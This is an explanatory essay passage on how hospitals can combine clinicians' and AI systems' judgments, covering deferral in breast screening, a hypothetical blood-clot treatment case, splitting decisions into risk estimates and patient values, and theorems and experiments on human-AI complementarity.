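Deferral also removes the rise in disputes that would reveal a faulty AI under arbitration. If an AI breaks down but stays confident, its scores will still fall in the ranges where it decides alone, and no person will review its wrong answers.

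A prospective trial in Spain tested a form of deferral without this blind spot. The AI could clear low-risk scans alone, whereas in the Swedish screening trial at least one radiologist had read every scan. According to an abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, 31,301 women took part between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers applied both this strategy and ordinary double reading to the women's scans, so they could see how radiologists judged the scans that the AI had cleared.

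AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under double reading, and recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%. Radiologists also had the AI's help with the remaining scans, so the extra cancers don't show that deferral alone improves detection. The AI cleared scans based on its risk rating, a simpler rule than CoDoC's, which compares the AI with the clinicians at each score.

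Once a hospital stops reading every scan twice, it loses that comparison. It could keep part of the comparison by sending a random sample of the AI's cases to clinicians who do not know the AI's answer. In the three-band example, checking one in twenty of the machine's cases would add about 38 readings to the human's 250. The sample would catch few individual errors, but it would keep the joint record up to date in the bands where people no longer routinely read the scans.

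## Treating a blood clot when human and machine know different things

A deferral system assigns each whole case to either the person or the machine. This wastes information when each has information about the patient that the other lacks. Pozzi and colleagues base their argument about disagreement in medicine on an invented case of this kind.

A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant such as heparin, which stops clots from forming or growing but makes bleeding more likely. This patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding.

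An imaginary AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose. The hospital has used PE-TER for over five years, and it performs about as well as doctors. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable to her and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences.

There is no established right answer on whether to treat, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. Acute pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of untreated patients, but studies suggest that clots this small may not always need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily.

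### Objections to deferring, overruling and asking a colleague

Some philosophers argue that a doctor who cares about the evidence should defer to a system with a better record. Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often exaggerate how well medical AI performs, and that performance is only one consideration. PE-TER can compare this patient with many others, but it cannot observe how ill the patient looks or process everything the patient tells Dr Parker. If she simply followed PE-TER, she would also struggle to explain the treatment to the patient.

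The paper is inconsistent about what information PE-TER uses. PE-TER can supposedly tailor its advice to people at high risk of bleeding, yet it recommends the full dose for a patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding because that dose worked best for patients who were stable and otherwise healthy. If the recommendation doesn't account for this patient's conditions, it is an ordinary mistake, and Dr Parker can correct it without any theory of disagreement.

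Laws and guidelines that let doctors overrule an AI rarely specify when they should. Pozzi and colleagues worry that a doctor who dislikes algorithms could reject good advice. They also think a choice between accepting and rejecting the output leaves out compromises. For example, PE-TER's recommendation might persuade Dr Parker to prescribe a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose.

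Calling a second doctor, as the rule of disagreement requires, could delay urgent treatment. That doctor might also suggest a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots. Even if the two doctors then agreed, they might still disagree with PE-TER.

According to Pozzi and colleagues, all three approaches share four assumptions:

- People should always resolve a disagreement with an AI.
- Whoever has epistemic authority should settle it.
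- There is no problem when the doctor and the AI agree.
- A doctor and an AI that disagree are opponents.

Epistemic authority here has a strong meaning, taken from the philosopher Arnon Keren. An authority's opinion on a question gives you a reason to disregard your other evidence. Pozzi and colleagues think neither the doctor nor the AI deserves this status. Doctors usually need to weigh an AI's output against other evidence, and a doctor with this kind of authority would have no reason to consider the output.

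### Replies to the critique

The patient still has to either receive the drug or go without it. Dr Parker wanted to monitor the patient, so if the hospital leaves the disagreement unresolved while the patient waits, it has in effect followed her advice. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that doctors could suspend judgment, gather more evidence or repeat a test, but their main objection to a second opinion was that it takes time, and these steps do too. If the patient is stable enough to monitor, the doctor probably also has time to phone a colleague.

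Their preferred solution is also close to one they criticise. A doctor who reads PE-TER's recommendation, reconsiders and chooses a short course is working in an advisor design and has the final say. She can still do this if the law lets her override the machine. But advisor designs keep their weaknesses, including people's habit of rejecting good advice, as the radiologists did with knee scans.

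The critique of authority is convincing about how to weigh evidence, but less so about which rules to adopt. A doctor could treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence among others and still follow it nearly every time because its record was so good. A hospital can also give someone the last word without believing that person knows best. Pilots follow collision warnings partly because two crews have to coordinate, and that would be a good reason to follow them even if the controller's information were just as accurate.

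Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure could suit every disagreement, but a busy emergency department needs at least a default. They criticise overruling policies for not specifying when to overrule, yet leave their own criteria to future research. *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, by Pozzi and Jongsma, also leaves open which disagreements people need to resolve.

Dr Parker may have noticed something important about the patient, but a doctor who was merely too afraid of causing a bleed could defend her decision by appealing to context in the same words.

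In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) studied how doctors prescribed anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. They compared the doctors' choices with evidence from eight randomised trials. Most departures from the guidelines were not justified by measurable differences in how much patients would benefit, and stricter adherence could have prevented 24% more strokes.

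In a later paper, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues judge the doctors much more favourably. They point out that the main guideline scores a patient's risk of stroke but gives no explicit advice about bleeding. Among about 112,000 patients in the US veterans' health system, those whom the drug would protect most from stroke also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding. The researchers therefore modelled doctors' decisions under two assumptions about the extra bleeding that the drug causes. None of the simulated doctors did better than the guideline if this bleeding was unrelated to the drug's benefit, but more than 90% did if it was proportional to the patient's existing risk of bleeding.

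The trials could not show which assumption is right, because they were too small to measure how the harm varied and their untreated patients had a lower risk of bleeding than the veterans (2.7% against 5.0%). The doctors' apparently poor judgment may therefore have been good judgment about a harm that the guideline left out. This shows that a hospital needs to know which facts a doctor relied on before it can judge her decision. It doesn't show that doctors should overrule an AI about a lung clot, because the guideline is a simple points score for a different illness.

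### What the two sides disagree about

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response depends on where a disagreement comes from. They discuss differences over evidence, over how much it should count and over values. It also helps to separate predictions about what a treatment will do, because researchers can test those in a different way:

| Disagreement about | Example | Can accuracy data settle it? |
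|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is there a clot on the scan? | Yes, if a later test reveals the answer |
| Which evidence counts | Should the patient's appearance affect the estimate of risk? | Partly, by testing whether it improves predictions |
| Predicted effects | How much would the drug increase bleeding? | Only with trials or a good comparison group |
| How to weigh outcomes | Is a clot worse than a bleed? | No |

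*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives an example of a disagreement about facts. A doctor uses ultrasound to examine a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. A biopsy could show which was right, and after enough cases the hospital would know whether to trust the doctor or the tool. But a doctor who fears a negligence claim may order the biopsy even if she is still convinced that the lump is harmless.

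Evidence is harder to deal with. A hospital could record doctors' first impressions of patients and check whether adding them to PE-TER's data improved its predictions of bleeding. If it did, doctors' impressions would deserve some weight in general, though Dr Parker could still be wrong about this patient. People can also agree about the evidence but disagree about treatment, or recommend the same treatment for different reasons.

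Predicting the effects of a treatment raises the same problem that Allegheny County had with families it did not investigate. If the patient takes the drug and bleeds, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that plain accuracy is also a poor measure of treatment advice. A system that usually matched doctors' prescriptions would look accurate even if the prescriptions were bad.

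Experts disagree about the effects of leaving small lung clots untreated. *Risk for recurrent venous thromboembolism in patients with subsegmental pulmonary embolism* followed patients at 18 sites who did not receive anticoagulants because ultrasound had found no clots in the deep veins of their legs. Within 90 days, 1.8% of those aged 65 or younger had another clot, compared with 5.5% of older patients, according to Physician's Weekly. The older group had only 101 patients, so its true rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 12.7%.

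The study's researchers think these results support using anticoagulants. The American College of Chest Physicians suggests treating high-risk patients and only monitoring low-risk ones, Medicom reports. A randomised trial comparing anticoagulants with a placebo should help. Recruitment in France ended in March 2026, according to Santé.fr's *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients with Isolated Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*.

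Even perfect predictions would not settle how to weigh a clot against a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues note that PE-TER and Dr Parker could both be giving risk-averse advice, PE-TER to prevent clots and Dr Parker to prevent bleeds. Their past accuracy cannot show which outcome this patient would rather avoid.

### Dividing the decision

These differences suggest dividing the decision among different parties. Suppose, with invented figures, that treatment cuts the risk of serious clot harm from 3% to 1% and raises the risk of major bleeding from 2% to 8%. For every 100 patients like this one, treatment would prevent two cases of serious clot harm and cause six major bleeds. Treatment is worthwhile only if the patient considers serious clot harm more than three times as bad as a major bleed.

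Suppose treatment reduces the risk of clot harm by *c* and increases the risk of bleeding by *b*, and the patient considers *w* bleeds as bad as one case of clot harm. Treatment is worthwhile if *w* × *c* is greater than *b*, or equivalently if *w* is greater than *b*/*c*. Abaluck and colleagues use the same kind of formula to compare strokes with bleeds.

The machine would supply the risks. PE-TER instead recommends a treatment, which hides a value judgment. If the only options were the full dose and no treatment, recommending the full dose at these risks would assume that clot harm is more than three times as bad as a bleed. The developers may have built in that assumption without noticing, and Dr Parker can't see it.

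Dr Parker would then correct the risks for facts the machine lacks. Perhaps the patient mentions taking a lot of ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding in the gut and isn't in the records. She might raise the risk of bleeding to 4% without treatment and 14% with it. Treatment would then cause ten extra bleeds per 100 patients instead of six, and would be worthwhile only for someone who considered clot harm more than five times as bad as bleeding. If she learned instead that another hospital had cured the cause of the earlier bleeding, she might lower the risks to 1% and 5%, and treatment would be worthwhile for anyone who considered clot harm more than twice as bad.

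The patient would decide how much weight to give harm from a clot relative to a bleed. Someone who considered harm from a clot four times as bad should accept treatment based on the machine's original figures, refuse it after the ibuprofen correction, and accept it after the news of the cure. The decision changes only because the facts do, since the patient's values stay the same.

The same method can handle the compromise that Pozzi and colleagues want to keep available. Suppose a short course would leave a 1.5% risk of clot harm and a 4% risk of bleeding. This table shows the total expected harm per 100 patients, measured in bleeds, at the machine's original figures:

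| One case of clot harm is as bad as | No treatment | Short course | Full dose | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bleed | 5 | 5.5 | 9 | No treatment |
| 3 bleeds | 11 | 8.5 | 11 | Short course |
| 5 bleeds | 17 | 11.5 | 13 | Short course |
| 10 bleeds | 32 | 19 | 18 | Full dose |

The short course is best for patients whose weight is between about 1.3 and 8. Dr Parker and PE-TER could argue at length about the other two options even though most patients would be better off with neither.

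A frightened, breathless patient may find it hard to choose a weight, but it can be rough, since every weight from 2 to 7 leads to the same choice in the table. The doctor can also describe how 100 similar patients would fare under each option and ask which option the patient would prefer. If the patient is too ill to answer, someone else has to estimate the weight.

The doctor must also avoid counting the patient's fear twice. If an anticoagulant caused the earlier bleeding, that is evidence about the risk of another bleed, while how distressing the patient would find one affects how much weight to give it. If the patient thinks half of all people on the drug bleed, the doctor should explain the real risk before asking about preferences.

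Uncertainty about the risks may matter more than any of this. If we use the 90-day recurrence figures for older patients to measure clot harm, and assume that treatment still prevents two-thirds of it and causes six extra bleeds per 100 patients, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.9. The real thresholds would probably be higher, because not every new clot causes serious harm. If a machine showed only a single risk figure, its user couldn't see how uncertain the decision was.

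Dividing the decision doesn't stop a doctor from adjusting the risk estimates until they support what she already wanted to do. The hospital could ask her to record each new fact and her corrected figures before she sees which treatment the figures support. It could later check whether doctors' corrections had made the predictions of bleeding more accurate. The system could also show what information it lacks. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose in *Computer Says* that an AI should indicate when a recommendation also depends on the patient's own account.

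### Choosing which parts to ask a person about

Asking a person to assess every aspect of every case would save little work. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) study how to choose the most useful aspects to ask about, which they call human dispatching. An AI assesses every aspect of a case, and a rule selects a few for a person to assess as well. A statistical model then uses all of these assessments to predict the outcome. The researchers intend the prediction to inform a human decision, not replace it.

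They tested the method on peer review, in which researchers judge papers submitted to a conference. It might seem best to ask reviewers about the aspect on which they and the AI disagree most. These invented scores, from 0 to 1, show why that can be a mistake:

| Paper | Clarity, AI | Clarity, reviewer | Evidence, AI | Evidence, reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
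| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The average gap between the AI's scores and the reviewer's is 0.4 for clarity and only 0.15 for evidence. But the AI's clarity score is always 0.4 too high, so anyone who knew this could subtract 0.4 to get the reviewer's score. The AI gives every paper the same score for evidence, so only the reviewer can tell the strong papers from the weak ones.

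The reviewer's answer must also be relevant to the outcome. If the relationships are linear and the rule selects the same aspects for every paper, the value of asking about a single aspect is:

value = *β*² × *V*

*V* is the variance in the human's answers that the AI's answers cannot predict, and *β* is how much the outcome changes with that unpredicted part. In the example, *V* is 0 for clarity and 0.025 for evidence. If *β* is 4 for evidence, asking the human about evidence reduces the prediction's average squared error by 4² × 0.025, or 0.4, while asking about clarity doesn't reduce it because *V* is 0.

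Tan and colleagues tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided each review into ten aspects and tried to predict the reviewers' average score on a scale of 1 to 10. These are the average errors with GPT-5-mini, a fairly cheap model:

| Basis for the prediction | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The AI's own overall score | 1.87 |
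| The AI's assessments of ten aspects | About 0.70 |
| Reviewers' assessments of ten aspects | 0.481 |
| The AI's ten assessments and the reviewers' assessments of three | 0.475 |

With two other AI models, using three human aspects gave an error within 0.013 points of using all ten. The rule always selected the strength of the claims and evidence, originality, and significance, so a conference could have used a fixed list. Selecting two aspects by the largest predicted disagreement gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the rule did.

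These results are probably too favourable, because a language model extracted the reviewers' assessments from old reviews, and the scores to be predicted came from the same reviews. In a stricter test, the researchers took the assessments from one reviewer and the scores from the others. Three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement from using all ten. But it is easier to test whether a method predicts reviewers' opinions than whether those opinions are right, and nobody was actually reviewing papers this way.

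The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it and the scores hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess aspects like ethics, whatever the rule selects. Always including ethics added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy.

They have not tested the method in medicine, but it suggests how Dr Parker could best use her time. If doctors always estimated the risk of bleeding at two points above PE-TER's figure, the hospital could add the two points automatically. She would do better to find out things that vary from patient to patient and that PE-TER can't predict, such as medicines bought without a prescription. She should also ask every patient about a recent head injury. The answer will usually be no, so a rule based on variance might drop the question, but anticoagulants could be very dangerous for the few who say yes.

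### Who is better at what

A hospital can divide a decision sensibly only if it knows whether the human or the machine is better at each part. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) groups the possible differences between them by how the task is defined, what information each receives, how each processes it, and what each can produce. Broad claims about people and machines often concern only one of these.

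*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 opinion article in JAMA, makes the strongest case for deferring to machines. It argues that AI already matches or beats doctors at five cognitive tasks, and that once AI is consistently better, doctors using AI will probably provide worse care than AI alone. Ezekiel Emanuel, a co-author, expects doctors to make more mistakes by overruling good recommendations (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). Earlier experiments in which doctors rejected most of an AI's correct advice support that concern.

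One of the five tasks is defined as prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, so doing it well may not help the patient. Guidelines do not settle how to treat this patient's clot. For atrial fibrillation, Abaluck and colleagues found that following the guidelines strictly could be worse than choosing patients for treatment at random, depending on how the harm from bleeding varies. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, makes a similar point with a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI system improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the rate of treatment failure.

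Doctors' organisations make broad claims too. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that doctors have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Patients' wishes should affect how a hospital cares for them, but they are not evidence of whether a doctor or a machine is better at predicting a bleed.

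When people say that doctors understand context, they usually mean that doctors have information the machine lacks. Dr Parker knows more than PE-TER because she has spoken to the patient, and Pozzi and colleagues imagined a system that could not make full use of such a conversation. Language models can now interview patients, and the JAMA article lists gathering medical information as one of the five tasks. If a hospital gave the machine the patient's account, Dr Parker's advantage would shrink, though she might still notice things during an examination that nobody had entered into the system.

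A human and a machine can also differ in the actions available to them. Rastogi and colleagues note that child protection screeners can phone people for more information, while a model can only recommend whether to investigate. PE-TER chooses among treatments, but Dr Parker could order an ultrasound of the patient's legs and repeat it a week later, as the doctors did in the study of untreated clots. Being able to order the test is an advantage over PE-TER as described, though developers could add it to PE-TER's options.

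Some of the human and machine strengths listed in the taxonomy are out of date. Rastogi and colleagues describe standard machine-learning models as consistent because they give the same output for the same input, whereas people may change their minds. Language models often vary their answers too, and Jain and colleagues used that variation to measure an AI's confidence. Rastogi and colleagues also credit people with better explanations, although they warn that these explanations may not match how people really reached their decisions. Language models now write fluent explanations, and the same warning applies to them.

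Rastogi and colleagues also simulated two parties who predicted an outcome from ten pieces of information. When the parties shared most of the information, relying on only one party in each case was more often best. When each party had different information, combining their predictions within the same case was better. The simulation chose the ideal combination for each case, which no hospital could do. Still, it supports using both PE-TER's figures and Dr Parker's knowledge of the patient, provided that what she knows would change the estimate of risk.

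## When a combined decision is more accurate than either party

Combining two parties' estimates can lead to worse decisions than either party would make alone, even when both give sound probabilities. This can happen even if, like Dr Parker and PE-TER, each has information the other lacks.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a limit on what a rule for combining judgments can guarantee. They assume that every party is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if a calibrated doctor gives a group of patients an 80% chance of disease, 80% of them have it. A calibrated party can still be a poor judge. If 10% of patients are ill, a doctor who gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help distinguish ill patients from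 healthy ones.

Suppose a human and a machine judge the same yes-or-no cases, and each always says either 80% or 30%. Here are two invented sets of cases:

| Human's estimate | Machine's estimate | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 28 positive | 3 negative |
| 80% | 30% | 7 negative | 12 positive |
| 30% | 80% | 7 negative | 12 positive |
| 30% | 30% | 3 positive | 28 negative |
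| Total | | 45 | 55 |

In the first set, the human gives a probability of 80% to 35 cases, of which 28 are positive, and 30% to 10 cases, of which three are positive. The human is therefore calibrated, and so is the machine, which has the same figures. Both are also calibrated in the second set, where 12 of the 15 cases given 80% are positive, as are 12 of the 40 given 30%.

Either party alone would answer yes at 80% and no at 30%, and would get 35 of the first 45 cases right. If a hospital averages the two estimates, a split case comes out at 55%, so the answer is yes. Trusting the more confident party also gives yes, because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is. But all 14 split cases in the first set are negative, so both rules get them wrong. Both rules also get the three positives that both parties missed wrong, which leaves 28 cases right.

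A rule that keeps agreed answers can treat the split cases in four ways:

| Rule for split cases | Right in first set (of 45) | Right in second set (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the human | 35 | 40 |
| Follow the machine | 35 | 40 |
| Always say yes | 28 | 52 |
| Always say no | 42 | 28 |

Always answering no works very well in the first set and very badly in the second. Because the same pairs of estimates occur in both sets, a fixed rule has to treat each pair the same way in both. Only rules that always follow one party are safe in both sets.

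The theorem extends this to any number of parties and any fixed rule that turns their probabilities into a yes or a no. A rule that is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases, must in effect always follow the same party. The one real exception is that it may follow another party who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

To prove this, Peng and colleagues start with a rule that sometimes overrules each party. For each party, they take a combination of probabilities at which the rule overrules that party and build a set of cases in which doing so is a mistake. On this set, the rule does worse than that party and no better than any other. Mixing these sets produces one on which the rule does worse than every party.

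The exception applies to a calibrated party whose estimate is 100%, because that party is right every time, whatever the other party's estimate. An estimate of 95% isn't certain enough. It is an average over all the cases with that estimate, and the cases where the other party disagrees may be the ones that go wrong. In the first set, an estimate of 80% is right four times out of five overall, but never when the other party gives an estimate of 30%.

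The exception suggests a design in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. For example, a radiologist might notice that the AI has analysed the wrong patient's scan. But people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so the guarantee depends on how reliable their certainty is.

### What escapes the theorem

Peng and colleagues identify two things that make combining decisions work in other settings, one of which is independence. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that when jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more accurate than a single juror.

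Averaging isn't safe even when errors are independent. If the two parties' errors in the first set were independent, saying yes to split cases would give about 34 right answers on average and saying no about 36, compared with 35 for either party alone. Multiplying odds gives the better rule. An estimate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, 30% is 3 to 7, and the overall odds of a positive case are 31 to 14. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.77, or a probability of 44%, so the answer should be no. This requires knowing how common positive cases are and that the errors are independent, which nobody can assume when a doctor and an AI look at the same scan.

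The other way for a combined decision to be more accurate than either party is to use a record of both parties' past estimates and the outcomes. Anyone with this record for the first set can see that the cases where the parties disagree are always negative, and can get 42 of the 45 right by answering no to them. They can also see that the cases both parties put at 30% are all positive, so reversing the agreed answer there would make all 45 right. Systems that learn to defer rely on records of this kind, and the gain lasts only as long as the pattern holds.

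The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that every rule for combining judgments fails on some set of cases, but not how common such sets are. The two sets above are extreme because all the disagreements in each have the same right answer. Real disagreements are usually more mixed, and the endoscopists' final judgments of bowel lesions were more accurate than both their own first answers and the AI's. The endoscopists could also look at the lesion again, whereas the theorem covers rules that use only the probabilities.

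Whether averaging helps also depends on how errors are measured. Peng and colleagues note that averaging can never do worse than the less accurate party on squared error, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative). In the first set, averaging reduces the mean squared error from 0.171 to 0.152 but also cuts the number of right decisions from 35 to 28. For a negative case, 55% is a better estimate than 80%, but it still leads to the wrong decision because it is above 50%. Averaging may therefore be safer for estimating a risk than for deciding what to do about it.

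The proof covers only yes-or-no answers, and Peng and colleagues leave open the case of more than two options. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers a human and an AI who together produce a shortlist of possible answers. Its method uses two thresholds to decide which answers go on the list, and the joint lists were better than those of either party alone in several fields.

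### Right more than half the time

Campagner and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction. Instead of asking what a rule can guarantee, they ask what must be true of the decisions whenever complementarity occurs. Their answer has two conditions:

- Human correction: when the final decision sides with the human against the machine, it is right more often than wrong.
- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision sides with the machine against the human, it is right more often than wrong.

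If the final decision always keeps any answer the human and machine agree on, complementarity holds exactly when both conditions do. The final decision can then differ from the machine's answer only in disputes where the human's answer is chosen. Each of these gains a right answer if the human was right and loses one if the machine was right, so the final decisions are more accurate than the machine's only if the gains outnumber the losses. By the same reasoning, they are more accurate than the human's only if choosing the machine's answer in the other disputes gains more right answers than it loses.

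In the 1,000-case example, the doctor who can tell good advice from bad gets 890 cases right. She keeps her own answer in 100 disputes and is right in 70 of them, 40 more than the machine. She switches to the machine's answer in the other 150 disputes and is right in 120 of them, 90 more than if she had kept her first answers. If she instead switched blindly in 80% of disputes, she would fail the first condition, because she would be right in only 20 of the 50 disputes where she kept her answer.

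When one party is known to be more accurate, a combined decision that is more accurate than that party is more accurate than both, so only the decisions that overrule that party need checking. The combination can still be more accurate when people don't use advice well in every respect. The doctors who judged ulcerative colitis rejected correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it, yet their final answers were more accurate than both the AI's answers and their own first ones.

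Campagner and colleagues also consider people who sometimes change an answer that they and the AI agreed on. The final decisions are then more accurate than either party's only if the net gain from overruling each party is larger than the net loss from changing agreed answers. The orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures changed 16 shared right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10 shared errors, a net loss of six. But they gained a net 36 right answers by overruling the AI and a net 33 by accepting its advice, so they finished with 30 more right answers than the AI and 27 more than they had at first, out of 288.

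These conditions are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because no rule can ensure that they hold using probabilities alone. Both conditions fail in the first set of 45 cases, where averaging gives the human's answer in seven disputes and the machine's in seven others, and is wrong in all 14.

The result is only arithmetic, so it doesn't explain how to make people better at settling disputes. A hospital can still use it to decide what to measure, and the threshold is always one half, however accurate the parties are. The measurement requires many cases. With 100 disputes that went the doctor's way, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a true success rate of 55% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

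### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments in an afternoon and compare its forecasts with their own. But they have to run the experiments to find out who was right. Until then, they have a record of both sets of forecasts but not of the actual results.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) look for a rule that lets a scientist in this position use the AI and never do worse than by ignoring it, however good or bad the AI turns out to be. They assume that the scientist knows how reliable their own forecasts are and how these relate to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. They call this goal robust complementarity, although it is easier to meet than the usual standard of complementarity because the rule has to beat only the human.

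The same AI forecast can be a reason for a scientist to raise their own forecast or to lower it. Suppose the AI predicts a larger effect than the scientist expected it to predict. If the AI has information that the scientist lacks, the scientist's own forecast is probably too low. But if the AI mostly repeats the scientist's mistakes, its high forecast is a sign that the scientist's is too high. Without knowing which is true, the scientist can't safely adjust in either direction.

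Byun and Wilder prove that the problem disappears if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and the two parties' errors are not positively correlated. The scientist can then take the part of the AI's forecast that their own doesn't predict and add a small, cautious multiple of it. If the errors may be positively correlated, a safe adjustment exists only when:

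*γ* < *δ* × *N*

Here *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors (a measure of how far they rise and fall together), *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *N* is the share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is noise. It is harder to be sure that the AI will help when the human is a better forecaster. If *δ* is 0.5, a forecaster with 40% noise can tolerate an error covariance of up to 0.2, but an expert with 10% noise can tolerate only 0.05.

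If the scientist had the full joint record, any information in the AI's forecasts that the scientist's own forecasts lacked would be useful, however much the two sets of errors overlapped.

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment, Byun and Wilder propose a cautious version of the override rule. The human's decision stands unless even the most pessimistic reading of the AI's forecast supports changing it.

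Byun and Wilder then checked whether human and AI errors are correlated in practice, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They also tried instructing the models to reason differently from people. Only one of 12 attempts, which asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, made the correlation negative. In that case, the safe combination had about 6% less squared error than the human forecasts after calibration.

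The ForecastBench figure probably exaggerates how much people and AI share blind spots. If two good forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.7 in the same direction, though neither has reasoned badly. Such surprises correlate the errors of anyone forecasting the same events. The human forecasts are also unusual: their mean squared error before calibration was 0.514, while answering 50% to every question would have scored no worse than 0.25. The lower figure for social science is easier to believe. In that field, the safe combination improved slightly on the human forecasts even without special instructions.

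### Counting the same evidence twice

When a doctor and an AI both suspect a disease, the doctor may feel much surer. That is reasonable only if the two have different evidence. Treating shared information as if it came from separate sources is called correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large the mistake can be. A disease affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. If only one of them has judged the patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both have flagged the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

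If the AI simply repeats what the doctor saw, then out of 100,000 people, both would flag 70 who have the disease and 999 who don't, so the chance that a flagged person has the disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who assumed the two judgments were independent would think it was 83% and might start a dangerous treatment.

Amin and colleagues model the evidence as a pool of equally informative cues. The human sees some of them and the AI sees others, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. A person with correlation neglect gives double weight to every shared cue. This invented example applies their model to a person who sees nine cues, with two-thirds of the AI's cues shared and prior knowledge worth one more cue. The figures are average squared errors multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

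| Cues the AI sees | Human alone | AI alone | Human who double-counts | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 250 | 101 | 91 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 77 |
| 12 | 100 | 77 | 79 | 71 |

The weakest AI makes this person slightly less accurate, even though one of its three cues is new to them. With the middle one, the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone (complementarity). The strongest AI would do better deciding alone. Amin and colleagues find this sequence when overlap is moderate. When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps. When overlap is very high, the assisted person is never the best choice, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the unassisted person to the AI alone.

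The researchers conclude that AI alone will eventually be more accurate than a person using AI if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. In the table, however, the ideal combination is always best, because the person still has a cue that the AI lacks. AI alone is more accurate only because the person misuses what it provides. The model also treats the overlap between the person's cues and the AI's as a fixed feature of a task, so a better AI gains cues the person lacks and cues the person already has in the same proportions. Those proportions might change if developers gave the AI a new kind of data.

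People may more often give the AI too little weight than too much, as the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues did. The best policy in that experiment let the AI decide when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to people along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. The same person might make both mistakes, dismissing an AI that contradicts them and being too reassured by one that agrees.

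### What the experiments found on average

In 2024, the standard summary of the evidence was a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation, a measure called Hedges' *g*. A positive figure means that the combination did better:

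| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when humans alone were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

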